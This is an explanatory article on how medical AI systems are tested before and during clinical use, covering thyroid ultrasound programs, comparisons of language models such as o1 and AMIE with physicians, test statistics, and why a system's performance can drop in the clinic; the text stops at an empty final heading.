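# Checking medical AI before use and during use: test performance, clinician oversight and justified trust

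## What are the two ways of checking a medical AI system?

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that give a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested treatment. Older ones apply rules that people wrote. Many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) trained on large collections of medical data. Some of these read scans, some estimate risk from a patient's records, and some are assistants built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. The clinician still makes the decision. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) therefore treat the clinician and program working together as the thing to evaluate, because the effect on care depends on the program, its user and the place where they work.

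People can test a medical AI system before any clinician relies on it, using cases whose answers they already know. They can also check it during use, patient by patient and over time in the hospital's records.

One example is ultrasound of the thyroid, a gland at the front of the neck. *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment* gives a prevalence of 19% to 68% for lumps in the gland (nodules) under high-resolution ultrasound, and only a small proportion of these prove malignant. A clinician who finds a nodule grades features such as shape, margins and brightness on a standard risk scale, rather than diagnosing cancer from the image. The clinician then uses the grade and the nodule's size to decide whether to take cells with a fine needle for laboratory testing. Under the European version of the scale, EU-TIRADS, nodules in the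 most suspicious category warrant this biopsy above 10 mm, and those in the category below it above 15 mm.

S-Detect for Thyroid, a program on Samsung ultrasound machines, adds a step to this routine. According to *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), the operator freezes the best image and selects the region around the nodule; the program then measures the nodule, describes it in the terms of the risk scale and labels it "Possibly benign" or "Possibly malignant". The label may lead a clinician to biopsy a nodule they had meant to leave alone, or to hold off on a biopsy they had planned. The clinician may also look again and keep to the original judgement, which counts as an override if it goes against the label. Some thyroid programs go further and output a biopsy recommendation or a follow-up interval, though *Artificial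 intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* says that licensed clinicians must confirm the final decision.

### In-vitro validation and in-situ oversight

In-vitro validation means testing a system before deployment, on cases where its output does not affect patients' care. To test a program that labels thyroid nodules as benign or malignant, researchers would run it on stored ultrasound images of nodules that a laboratory has since diagnosed, and count how often its labels match the diagnoses. The laboratory diagnosis is the reference standard, the answer researchers treat as correct.

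The term comes from biology, where "in vitro" (Latin for "in glass") describes experiments in a dish or test tube, outside the living body. In-vitro validation is unrelated to the regulatory category "in vitro diagnostic", which covers tests on samples such as blood. A program that reads ultrasound images analyses no samples, so in-vitro validation does not place it in that category. Papers on medical AI more often call this kind of evaluation "preclinical" or "in silico".

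In-situ oversight means checking a system while clinicians use it in patient care. The clinician who sees each output can compare it with the scan, the patient's history and the physical examination before acting. The hospital can track over time how often the program flags nodules, how often clinicians override it, and how many flagged nodules turn out benign. Clinicians usually have to act before they know the correct answer, unlike researchers, who know the answer for every test case and have no patient to treat.

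### What a test on stored cases measures

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence*, provide a large example. They ran a commercial program, ITS100, on images of 4,572 nodules from two Chinese hospitals. Radiologists had found every one of these nodules suspicious enough to biopsy. Laboratory results showed that 1,438 were malignant and 3,134 benign. (The program's manufacturer appears among the authors' affiliations.)

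Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags. ITS100 flagged 1,315 of the 1,438 malignant nodules, a sensitivity of 91.4%.

Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged. ITS100 correctly classified 2,719 of the 3,134 benign nodules, a specificity of 86.8%.

Both measures describe how the program classified nodules whose true diagnosis was known. A clinician looking at a flagged nodule needs to know how likely it is to be cancer. This is measured by the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really have the disease, which was 76% in this test (1,315 of 1,730). That figure depends heavily on how common cancer is among the nodules tested, and cancer was common in this group, which radiologists had already picked out as suspicious.

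Many systems compute a score and then apply a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off produces a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises how well the score separates malignant from benign nodules. Ni and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91, which means that a randomly chosen malignant nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one about 91 times in 100. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

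A system is well calibrated if the risks it reports match how often the disease is found. If it gives 100 nodules a 20% risk of cancer, about 20 of them should prove malignant. A system can have a good AUC and poor calibration. Suppose a fault halved every risk that a well-calibrated system reported. The AUC would not change, because the nodules would still be ranked in the same order. But nodules with a reported risk of 10% would be malignant 20% of the time, and a clinician who biopsied only above 15% would not biopsy them. Calibration does not apply to a program such as S-Detect, which outputs only a label and no risk.

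Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right. Accuracy can hide poor performance on one type of case. Edström and colleagues had 20 operators scan the same five patients, one of whom had cancer, and S-Detect's average accuracy was 71.3%. It was right in every scan of the benign cyst and one other benign nodule, and in 15% of the scans of the cancer. One cancer is far too few to estimate the program's sensitivity, but the example shows why sensitivity and specificity should be reported separately.

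### The stages between test and routine use

Several kinds of study come between a test on stored images and everyday use. Vasey and colleagues noted in 2022 that the field had no agreed names for these stages, and lists still differ. For example, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages, two of them retrospective, but has no separate stage for studies in which clinicians and the system judge the same cases. The sequence in the table includes these studies.

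| Stage | Who sees the system's output | Can care change? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Researchers, after the care is over | No |
| Reader study | Clinicians in an experiment, or researchers only if the system competes against them | No |
| Silent trial | Researchers, while the care is under way | No |
| Early live evaluation | A small group of treating clinicians | Yes, for few patients |
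| Randomised trial | Treating clinicians in the AI group | Yes, in that group |
| Routine monitoring | All clinicians who use the system; hospital staff review the record | Yes, for every patient |

Retrospective tests and reader studies are in-vitro validation. Clinician oversight begins with early live evaluation, when the clinicians treating the patient first have an output to check. A silent trial falls between the two. It runs in the clinic on live data, but the treating clinicians don't see the output, so they can neither catch the system's errors nor be misled by them.

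A reader study can compare clinicians with the system, or compare clinicians' performance with and without its help. In a small study of the first kind, Ni and colleagues asked 21 radiologists to pick out the probably benign nodules from 30 images. Other radiologists had already found all of these nodules suspicious, which put the human readers at a disadvantage. In a comparison of the second kind, radiologists' AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.908 with the help of ThyGPT, a thyroid system cited in *A Prospective Study on Challenges in the Management of Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules*.

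In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial or shadow evaluation, the system runs on patients as they arrive, but the people treating them do not see its results. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* (Kotan and Evren, 2026) came close to this design. At the time of each biopsy at a Turkish university hospital, an investigator uploaded ultrasound images of the nodule to ChatGPT and asked for a category on the American risk scale. The radiologists had no access to the answers. Under the scale's size thresholds, ChatGPT's categories would have led to biopsies of 469 of the 1,009 nodules, compared with 993 under the radiologists' categories.

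Kotan and Evren state that every patient in the study had a biopsy, so the difference of 524 is modelled. Surgery provided a firm diagnosis for only 73 nodules. Kotan and Evren also did not record which version of ChatGPT they used, so another hospital could not repeat the test exactly. Their study is prospective, meaning that they collected the data as patients came in, but *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that a prospective study in which the system only runs alongside care is not evidence of benefit. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 such evaluations in papers from 2015 to 2025, with widely varying terms and methods, and found no formal guidelines for conducting them.

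A wrong output can first harm a patient during early live evaluation, when small studies test a system on decisions that affect real care. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for these studies, which Vasey and colleagues developed with 151 experts from 18 countries through two rounds of questionnaires and a consensus meeting. They compare this stage to phases 1 and 2 of drug testing, where researchers look at safety and early performance before a large trial of efficacy. The checklist has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. The items include descriptions of the intended users and the system's planned place in the care pathway, and the guideline emphasizes human factors, the study of how a tool and its users affect each other.

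The guideline makes a control group optional because studies at this stage are usually too small to show whether the system works better than ordinary care. Developers may also modify the system during the study, provided they do so safely and report the changes, whereas unplanned changes partway through a comparative trial would make the result hard to interpret.

DECIDE-AI sets a minimum for what authors should report, and Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence to it as a sign of a good study. An author who has not examined how users improve with practice can satisfy the relevant item by saying so and giving a reason. The expert group left out items on whether users can interpret the system's outputs and how far they trust them, because it found no accepted way to measure either. DECIDE-AI also doesn't cover legal requirements, because they differ between jurisdictions.

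A study's title does not always show its stage of evaluation. Edström and colleagues call their study a clinical trial, and it did involve real patients and hands-on scanning. But the five patients already had biopsy results and had volunteered for extra scans, so the 20 operators' conclusions could not change anyone's treatment. DECIDE-AI defines a live evaluation as one in which decisions directly affect care, so this study does not qualify. It resembles a reader study in which the readers also made their own images.

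In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients, clinicians or whole clinics by chance to care with or without the system, and compare the results. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two further guidelines for these trials, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the report. Once the system is adopted, there is no longer a comparison group, so checking relies on monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of work on the period after adoption, found many calls for clear ownership and reporting channels but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their systems.

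A system may not go through all of these stages. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists AI devices for eye images by the highest level of published evidence its search found. LumineticsCore, a system for retinal images, had been tested in a randomised trial. SELENA+ had been tested in a silent study, OphtAI had only retrospective tests, and the search found no published evidence for DeepDee.

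### Three things to judge

A study may measure the accuracy of a medical AI system, the accuracy of clinicians using it, or patient outcomes. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the others. An excellent system won't change clinicians' decisions if they ignore it. A mediocre system may still improve decisions if clinicians catch most of its errors and benefit from its correct answers.

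Edström and colleagues measured the accuracy of S-Detect separately from that of the people using it. S-Detect was right in 71.3% of cases on average, ranging from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' biopsy recommendations were right in 69.8% of cases before they saw its label and in 69.3% afterwards. They changed their recommendation in 11 cases, four times from wrong to right and seven times from right to wrong. Students made seven of the 11 changes. The study included five patients, too few to rule out that S-Detect helps in general. The two sets of percentages should also be compared with care, because S-Detect was judged against laboratory results and the biopsy recommendations against the consensus of three experts.

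The same program had looked much better in a retrospective comparison. *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels* reported an AUC of 0.884 for S-Detect and 0.749 for junior physicians. The study compared the program's accuracy with theirs, so it does not show what junior physicians would do when they saw its label. In *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*, Vasey (2023) reviewed 37 studies and found no robust evidence that using such systems was associated with better diagnoses by clinicians.

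It seems better to check patient outcomes separately from treatment decisions, since a changed decision may not help the patient. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, proposes a somewhat different division into technical, workflow and clinical validity, and includes both changed treatment decisions and patient outcomes in clinical validity. He makes the sensible point that higher sensitivity does not help patients if their treatment stays the same. Outcomes are also harder to study. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, on AI that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery, notes that damage to the main bile duct, the injury such a system should prevent, is rare. Showing a benefit would probably take comparisons across many hospitals and long follow-up,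 and accuracy results cannot replace them.

If clinicians had followed ITS100 in the test by Ni and colleagues, they would have biopsied 415 benign thyroid nodules instead of 3,134, but 123 cancers would have gone without a biopsy. It is hard to tell from these counts whether patients would have been better off. Thyroid cancer often grows slowly, and Ni and colleagues worry about overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have troubled the patient. Some of the 123 missed cancers might have done no harm, and some of the 1,315 flagged ones might have led to surgery that the patient did not need. Ni and colleagues recommend active surveillance for nodules that would go without a biopsy under the program, and only follow-up of these patients could show how they fare.

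## What does a test against physicians show?

A clinic cannot decide whether to use ITS100 from its sensitivity of 91.4% alone, because the clinic's own radiologists might have found more of the same thyroid cancers, or fewer. To find out, researchers can run a reader study, in which they score the system and physicians on the same cases.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, trace the practice of testing medical programs on difficult cases back to a 1959 paper by Ledley and Lusted. For decades the programs did so poorly that comparing them with physicians was of little interest. Language models do far better, but most studies of their diagnostic ability still didn't compare them with physicians, and those that did were often small. The systematic review *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large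 Language Models* lists comparisons that used only six neonatal cases or 26 eye cases, as well as one that used 758 emergency cases.

### How researchers build the test

Some researchers write their own test cases. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes (written patient cases) about urological emergencies, including borderline cases and cases with misleading clues. Others use published cases, such as the diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, or real patients' hospital records. The choice of cases limits what a score can show. The journal's puzzles are among the hardest in medicine, so a score on them is a poor guide to how often a system would be right in an ordinary clinic.

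Each case then needs a reference standard. Whoever writes a vignette also decides the correct answer. For a real patient, the diagnosis may become clear only after days in hospital, so physicians may have to read the record afterwards and agree on a diagnosis. The reference standard can also come from the physicians who treated the patient. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models with the urgency grades that physicians had given 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best models matched 61.7% of the grades. A model cannot outperform the physicians in this design, because every disagreement counts as the model's error, even when the model was right.

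Researchers must also decide which physicians to compare with the AI, and what those physicians may see and use. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), Google's first study of its consultation system AMIE, had physicians consult by text chat and warned that this did not represent usual practice. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same guardrails as AMIE. Equal conditions make the comparison fairer, but they can stop clinicians from working as they normally would.

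People scoring the answers may favour one side if they know who wrote what, and removing the names is not enough to prevent this because physicians and language models write differently. For real emergency-room cases, Brodeur and colleagues therefore converted every answer into a ranked list of at most five diagnoses with the abbreviations spelled out. An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports that an emergency physician compared 100 converted lists with the originals and found one error. Two physicians then scored each list from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that it contained the exact diagnosis. They were also asked to guess whether a person or a machine had written it, but one answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%.

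Because the model and the physicians answer the same cases, researchers can compare them case by case. Cases on which both do equally well do not show which is better. In a comparison of two models on 70 journal cases, for example, OpenAI's o1-preview and the older GPT-4 did equally well on 48. The newer model did better on 17 and GPT-4 on 5, so the comparison depends on those 22.

A score also depends on which physicians took part and how hard the cases were. In one earlier study that Brodeur and colleagues drew on, 46 physicians using ordinary resources produced 197 results on only five different cases, so these are far from 197 independent pieces of evidence. Brodeur and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for differences between cases and between participants.

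### OpenAI's o1 models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 in December 2024. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview in five experiments on written cases, then tested o1 on real patients' records. Newer models had replaced both before *Science* published the study in April 2026.

On 143 journal cases, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 70.7% to 84.8%. The interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and it narrows with more cases. The correct diagnosis came first on the list in 52% of cases. On a subset of 101 cases, the model did better than a physician baseline from an earlier study.

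Another experiment used 20 teaching cases, each split into four stages. Two physicians graded how well each answer set out its reasoning. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, fully qualified physicians on 28 of 80, and physicians still in specialist training on 16 of 72. For a measure closer to patient safety, researchers listed the diagnoses that a physician must not miss in each case. o1-preview named a median of 92% of them from the first information available, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or either group of physicians.

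The gap was largest on the five cases about treatment decisions, where the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using resources such as internet searches. The statistical model put the difference at 48.4 percentage points (38.3 to 58.5). In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a reply to the study, allenlimd argues that the gap in median scores cannot be clearly attributed to the model's superiority. One reason for caution is that the physicians' scores came from an earlier study, so no scorers judged both sets of answers together without knowing which came from the model.

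On six diagnostic vignettes, the model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians with ordinary resources. The estimated difference was 20.2 points, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the result is compatible with no difference. The physicians' scores came from a trial of GPT-4 that Dirnagl, in *AI in Medicine*, criticised for using six cases and an unvalidated scale. Recruiting more than the trial's fifty physicians would not have made up for having so few cases.

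The emergency-room experiment is more informative about practice. According to the earlier version, the researchers randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks. All were later admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. At three points in each visit, o1 and two internal medicine physicians received the same text from the record and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians established the final diagnosis from each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and scored the lists. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

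| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, these percentages correspond to 51 of 76 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the physicians. A standard formula gives o1's result a 95% interval of about 56% to 77%, so the percentages are rough estimates. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points. At admission, o1 was ahead of the better physician by only two patients.

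The task was also narrower than emergency medicine. Triage staff mainly decide how urgently patients need care, and they see people who will go home the same day, whereas the study included only patients whom the hospital went on to admit. The records also already contained other clinicians' judgments, including a presumptive diagnosis in the triage data and the admitting doctors' assessment and plan in the admission data. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, makes a similar point in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He thinks the models are very good at combining information that a physician has gathered, but not at the parts of diagnosis that involve examining the patient or calling other people.

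### AMIE's consultations with actors

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) conducts consultations itself. Google tests it with the objective structured clinical examination, a format from medical training in which actors play patients from a script and examiners grade the consultation. In the first study, which used text chat and 149 scenarios, AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than those of primary care physicians. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) let the actors upload skin photographs, laboratory results and heart tracings.

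Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, compared AMIE with physicians on video calls. They note that earlier text-based studies may have underestimated physicians, who are more used to consulting by telephone or video. Fifteen actors acted out 100 scenarios with AMIE and again with one of 10 primary care physicians, who had an average of 4.5 years' experience after their training. A separate panel of 20 physicians graded the consultations. Some scenarios involved no disease, to test whether AMIE or the physician would diagnose one anyway.

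AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 91% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the physicians. If these percentages are treated as counts out of 100, their 95% intervals are roughly 84% to 95% and 68% to 84%. When a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top three counted, the scores were 98% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The panel also used a 20-point checklist written for each scenario, on which AMIE averaged 83% and the physicians 68%. Consultations took about nine minutes for both AMIE and the physicians.

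A large part of AMIE's lead came from physical examination. AMIE scored 72% for guiding patients through examinations, such as movements of a painful joint, while the physicians scored 39%. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have kept to the habits of in-person practice, where they do the examination themselves. They also say that further research is needed on whether the extra examinations are necessary. A checklist that gives points for an examination will favour AMIE even if the examination would not have changed the treatment.

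The physicians had to turn their cameras off because AMIE has no face. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that this made the consultations less realistic and that seeing a physician helps patients trust that physician. The graders were not fully blinded, since AMIE's voice is audibly synthetic. The statistical tests compared results scenario by scenario and did not account for differences between individual physicians. With only 10 physicians, another group might have scored noticeably higher or lower.

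The study provides little evidence about frail or very ill patients. It left out children, hospital inpatients, skin conditions and anything else an actor could not simulate, and older actors were hard to recruit. Google employees carried out the study with funding from Google's parent company, Alphabet. They state that AMIE is not ready for real-world clinical use.

### A comparison on 546 hospital admissions

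Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a larger test on real patients in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. Their system, Decision2Care, starts with the patient's history and requests examination findings, laboratory results and scans step by step. At each step it gives a probability for every option. They ran it on 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from the same Boston hospital that Brodeur and colleagues used.

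Decision2Care's diagnosis matched the recorded one in 86.5% of cases (83.6% to 89.2%). In an earlier study, four physicians worked up a random sample of 290 admissions and diagnosed 225 correctly, or 77.6% (72.4% to 82.0%). Most of the 546 admissions used to test Decision2Care came from the same benchmark as those 290, but the mix of diseases differed. After adjusting for this, Bao and colleagues estimated their system's accuracy at 84.6% (80.2% to 88.7%).

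The adjusted lead is therefore about seven points, and the two intervals overlap slightly. The system and the physicians were not scored on the same set of cases, so this is weaker evidence than a case-by-case comparison. Every patient also had one of 12 diseases, whereas an emergency department sees many more. Bao and colleagues also ran language-model agents on the same admissions, and these reached 86.1% to 91.7%, depending on the model.

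### What known cases make possible

Researchers can run a program on the same case many times without it remembering earlier runs, whereas a physician may remember the case. Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care five times on each admission, and its overall accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 87.0%. They then tested 14 variants with reworded questions, reordered options or reformatted records, and accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 percentage points. When they removed the results of two blood tests, lipase and amylase, accuracy on patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, which showed how much the system relied on those results for that disease.

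A test that uses written cases can include rare diseases on purpose. A hospital may see very few patients with Fournier gangrene, a urological emergency, so checking a system only on the patients who arrive could take years. Cai and colleagues included it in their vignettes, along with testicular torsion and other urgent conditions.

Researchers can also compare performance across groups of patients. Decision2Care diagnosed appendicitis correctly in 99.9% of runs but cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, in only 77.7%. Of its 144 wrong answers on cholecystitis, 103 were gallstones without inflammation. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 86.5% would have hidden this difference. Such comparisons could also show whether a system does worse for older patients or for people who speak another language. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in the Science Media Centre's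 *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that Brodeur and colleagues' study has no such analysis. But the study had 76 patients, so most subgroups would have been too small to be very informative.

Perhaps the main advantage of such a test is that serious mistakes harm nobody. In one journal case, the patient had encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function, and the key test was her blood ammonia level. o1-preview proposed 20 tests and other investigations, including a bone marrow biopsy and genetic testing, but left out ammonia. In some consultations, AMIE did not advise the patient about warning signs that need urgent attention. In another, the patient moved the wrong knee during an examination and AMIE did not notice. Nagda and colleagues also tested AMIE on short recordings, where it recognised tremor 24% of the time and nystagmus, an involuntary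 eye movement, 3% of the time. A clinician who knows about these weaknesses can check for these signs personally.

### No dangerous errors in 100 cases

A system that makes a dangerous error in one of every 50 patients, on average, could by luck make none in a test of 100 cases, so a test without dangerous errors doesn't show that such errors are extremely rare.

If the true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance of getting through one case safely is 1 − p. The chance of getting through 100 independent cases is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

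(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. So 100p is about 3, and p is about 3% (2.95% without the approximations). More generally, the rule of three states that after n cases without an error, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by n.

A true rate of 3% would mean 300 dangerous errors in every 10,000 patients. If the true rate were 1%, the system would have a 37% chance of completing the 100-case test without a dangerous error. To lower the upper limit to one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error. The emergency-room experiment with o1 had 76 patients, AMIE's video study had 100 scenarios and the test of Decision2Care had 546 admissions.

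The upper limit on the miss rate is much higher for small groups. Decision2Care was right in all five runs on each of the nine patients with meningitis, but nine patients without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 28%. Repeating the runs doesn't lower this limit, because it doesn't add patients. (The rule of three gives 33%, but it is a rough approximation for so few cases.)

The rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the patients the system will meet, and that the graders would have noticed any dangerous error. Written scenarios are not such a sample. If AMIE had made no dangerous error in its 100 scenarios, the 3% limit would apply only to scenarios of that kind, and the rate among real patients could be higher or lower. Even a random sample gives a limit only for the hospital and period it came from, because performance can change when a system is deployed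 elsewhere.

### Where the comparison can mislead

Journals publish cases with their answers, so a language model may have seen the test cases during training and could recall a diagnosis that it could not have worked out. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's results on cases published before and after its training data ended in October 2023. The model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

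That is only weak reassurance. The percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases, of which the model got 25 right. With so few, the data are compatible with accuracy anywhere from 10 points higher to 23 points lower on the later cases than on the earlier ones. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, considers contamination unlikely but thinks that only a prospective study could remove the doubt. Unpublished cases offer some protection. The six diagnostic vignettes had been kept private for this reason, and it is hard to see how the model could have memorised the emergency-room records.

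Test cases can also give away the answer more directly, for example when a patient's history already names the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues excluded such admissions.

The restrictions on physicians are harder to remove. In the emergency-room experiment, physicians could not examine the patient, ask a question or order a test. Those limits suit a system that works only with text, but they prevent physicians from doing much of what they do well. A win under these conditions shows that the system is better at interpreting a written record, but not that it would be better than the treating physician or that this physician would do better with its help.

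Experts may also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. In the emergency-room experiment, the two scorers gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed their differences. Their kappa was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the scorers did not know who had written each list, their disagreements probably did not favour either side, but they add noise to a comparison that depends on a handful of patients. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* quotes David Liebovitz of Northwestern Medicine as saying that there is no agreed standard for measuring clinical reasoning.

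A model that matches physicians may still perform poorly, even when the reference standard is sound. In one experiment, 553 practitioners and o1-preview estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. For one patient with a positive test for urinary tract infection, the probability was no more than 8.3% according to the reference standard. The practitioners' median answer was 80% and o1-preview's was 90%. If the reference standard was right, either estimate would have led to unnecessary treatment.

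## Why can a system that passes its tests do worse in the clinic?

A system can do worse in the clinic even if researchers tested it properly. The disease may be much rarer among the clinic's patients than among the test cases. Staff may take poorer images than those in the test, or the hospital may treat different kinds of patients and record their care differently. A language model's answers also depend on what the user thinks to tell it.

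### Rare disease and false alarms

In the urinary infection case, the probability of infection was at most 8.3% even after a positive test. If a disease is very unlikely before a test, it can still be unlikely after a positive result, whether that result comes from a laboratory test or an AI system.

Suppose researchers test a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease. The system flags 450 of the 500 patients with the disease and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 without it. Of the 500 flagged patients, 450 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 90%.

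A clinic then uses the same system on 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have the disease. The system flags 18 of the 20 patients with the disease and 98 of the 980 without it. Only 18 of the 116 flagged patients have the disease, a positive predictive value of about 16%. The system is right in 90% of all cases, as it was in the test.

With p as the share of patients who have the disease, the general formula is:

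positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

For the clinic, this gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) = 0.155. The table shows how the same system would perform at other disease prevalences.

| Patients with the disease | Correct alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
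| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The positive likelihood ratio makes this calculation quicker. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, define it as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 90% / 10% = 9 for this system. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. A prevalence of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, which become 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. For a flagged patient in this clinic to have a 50% chance of disease, the ratio would have to be 49. With the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8%.

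A system with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In this clinic, an alarm raises the probability of disease from 2% to 16%, which may justify a cheap and safe second test, and only two of the 884 unflagged patients have the disease. But if a clinician remembers the system's 90% test result and treats every flagged patient, about five in six of those treated will not have the disease.

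The thyroid program ITS100 had a positive predictive value of 76% in a group where 31% of the nodules were malignant. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a group with 5% malignant nodules, its predictive value would be about 27%. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, therefore consider it inappropriate to apply a predictive value from patients who had surgery to the first assessment of a nodule. They add that sensitivity and specificity can change too, because surgeons operate on a selected group. The 27% is only an illustration, since nodules at a first assessment might include more that are obviously benign, which would help the program, and more small cancers, which might not.

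### A different image of the same nodule

In most tests of thyroid programs, researchers give the program the best of the ultrasound images that experienced operators have already made. Edström and colleagues tested S-Detect with images that its likely users made themselves. The 20 operators were eight medical students and 12 doctors training in ear, nose and throat surgery, nine of whom were senior. Five patients lay at separate stations, each with an ultrasound machine, and operators had ten minutes with each patient.

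The patients and machines stayed the same, so S-Detect's results for a patient could differ only because operators gave it different images or outlined the nodule differently. It labeled one benign nodule correctly in only 55% of scans.

S-Detect was not clearly more accurate when the operator had more experience. Two experts scored the operators' scanning technique out of 5, and the senior doctors averaged 4.3 while the students averaged 2.6. Yet S-Detect was right in 72.2% of the senior doctors' cases and 74.4% of the students'. It was right in 60% of the three junior doctors' cases, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

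The program's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% between operators, but chance would produce roughly this range, so it doesn't show that some operators reliably get better answers. Each operator scanned only five patients, so a single patient changes the score by 20 points. If the chance of a right answer depended only on the patient and not on the operator, then given the results for each patient, we would expect one or two of the 20 operators to get all five right and about one to get only two right. The study's stronger finding is that a new image of the same nodule can reverse the program's answer, which a test with one stored image per nodule cannot show.

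Other studies have had similar results. Edström and colleagues cite two studies of the breast version of S-Detect, in which the program gave inconsistent answers for 11.6% and 18.1% of lesions when they were imaged in two different planes. *Computer‐Aided Diagnosis in the Evaluation of Thyroid Nodules* reports moderate to strong agreement between users of a thyroid program on most nodule features, but weak agreement on shape.

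Equipment can have a similar effect. Li and Wang describe an experiment by Assaad and colleagues on a program that looks for thyroid cancer in cell samples. The researchers photographed the same 100 slides with a laboratory scanner and with a smartphone. The program's AUC was 0.978 on the scanner images and 0.895 on the phone images. After they trained it on images with varied colours, its AUC on the phone images rose to 0.960. Estimates from 100 slides are imprecise, but differences in the patients' disease cannot explain the drop because both sets of images showed the same slides. Developers could fix this fault because they could reproduce it, but it is harder to retrain a program for every way a person might hold an ultrasound probe.

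### Moving to another hospital

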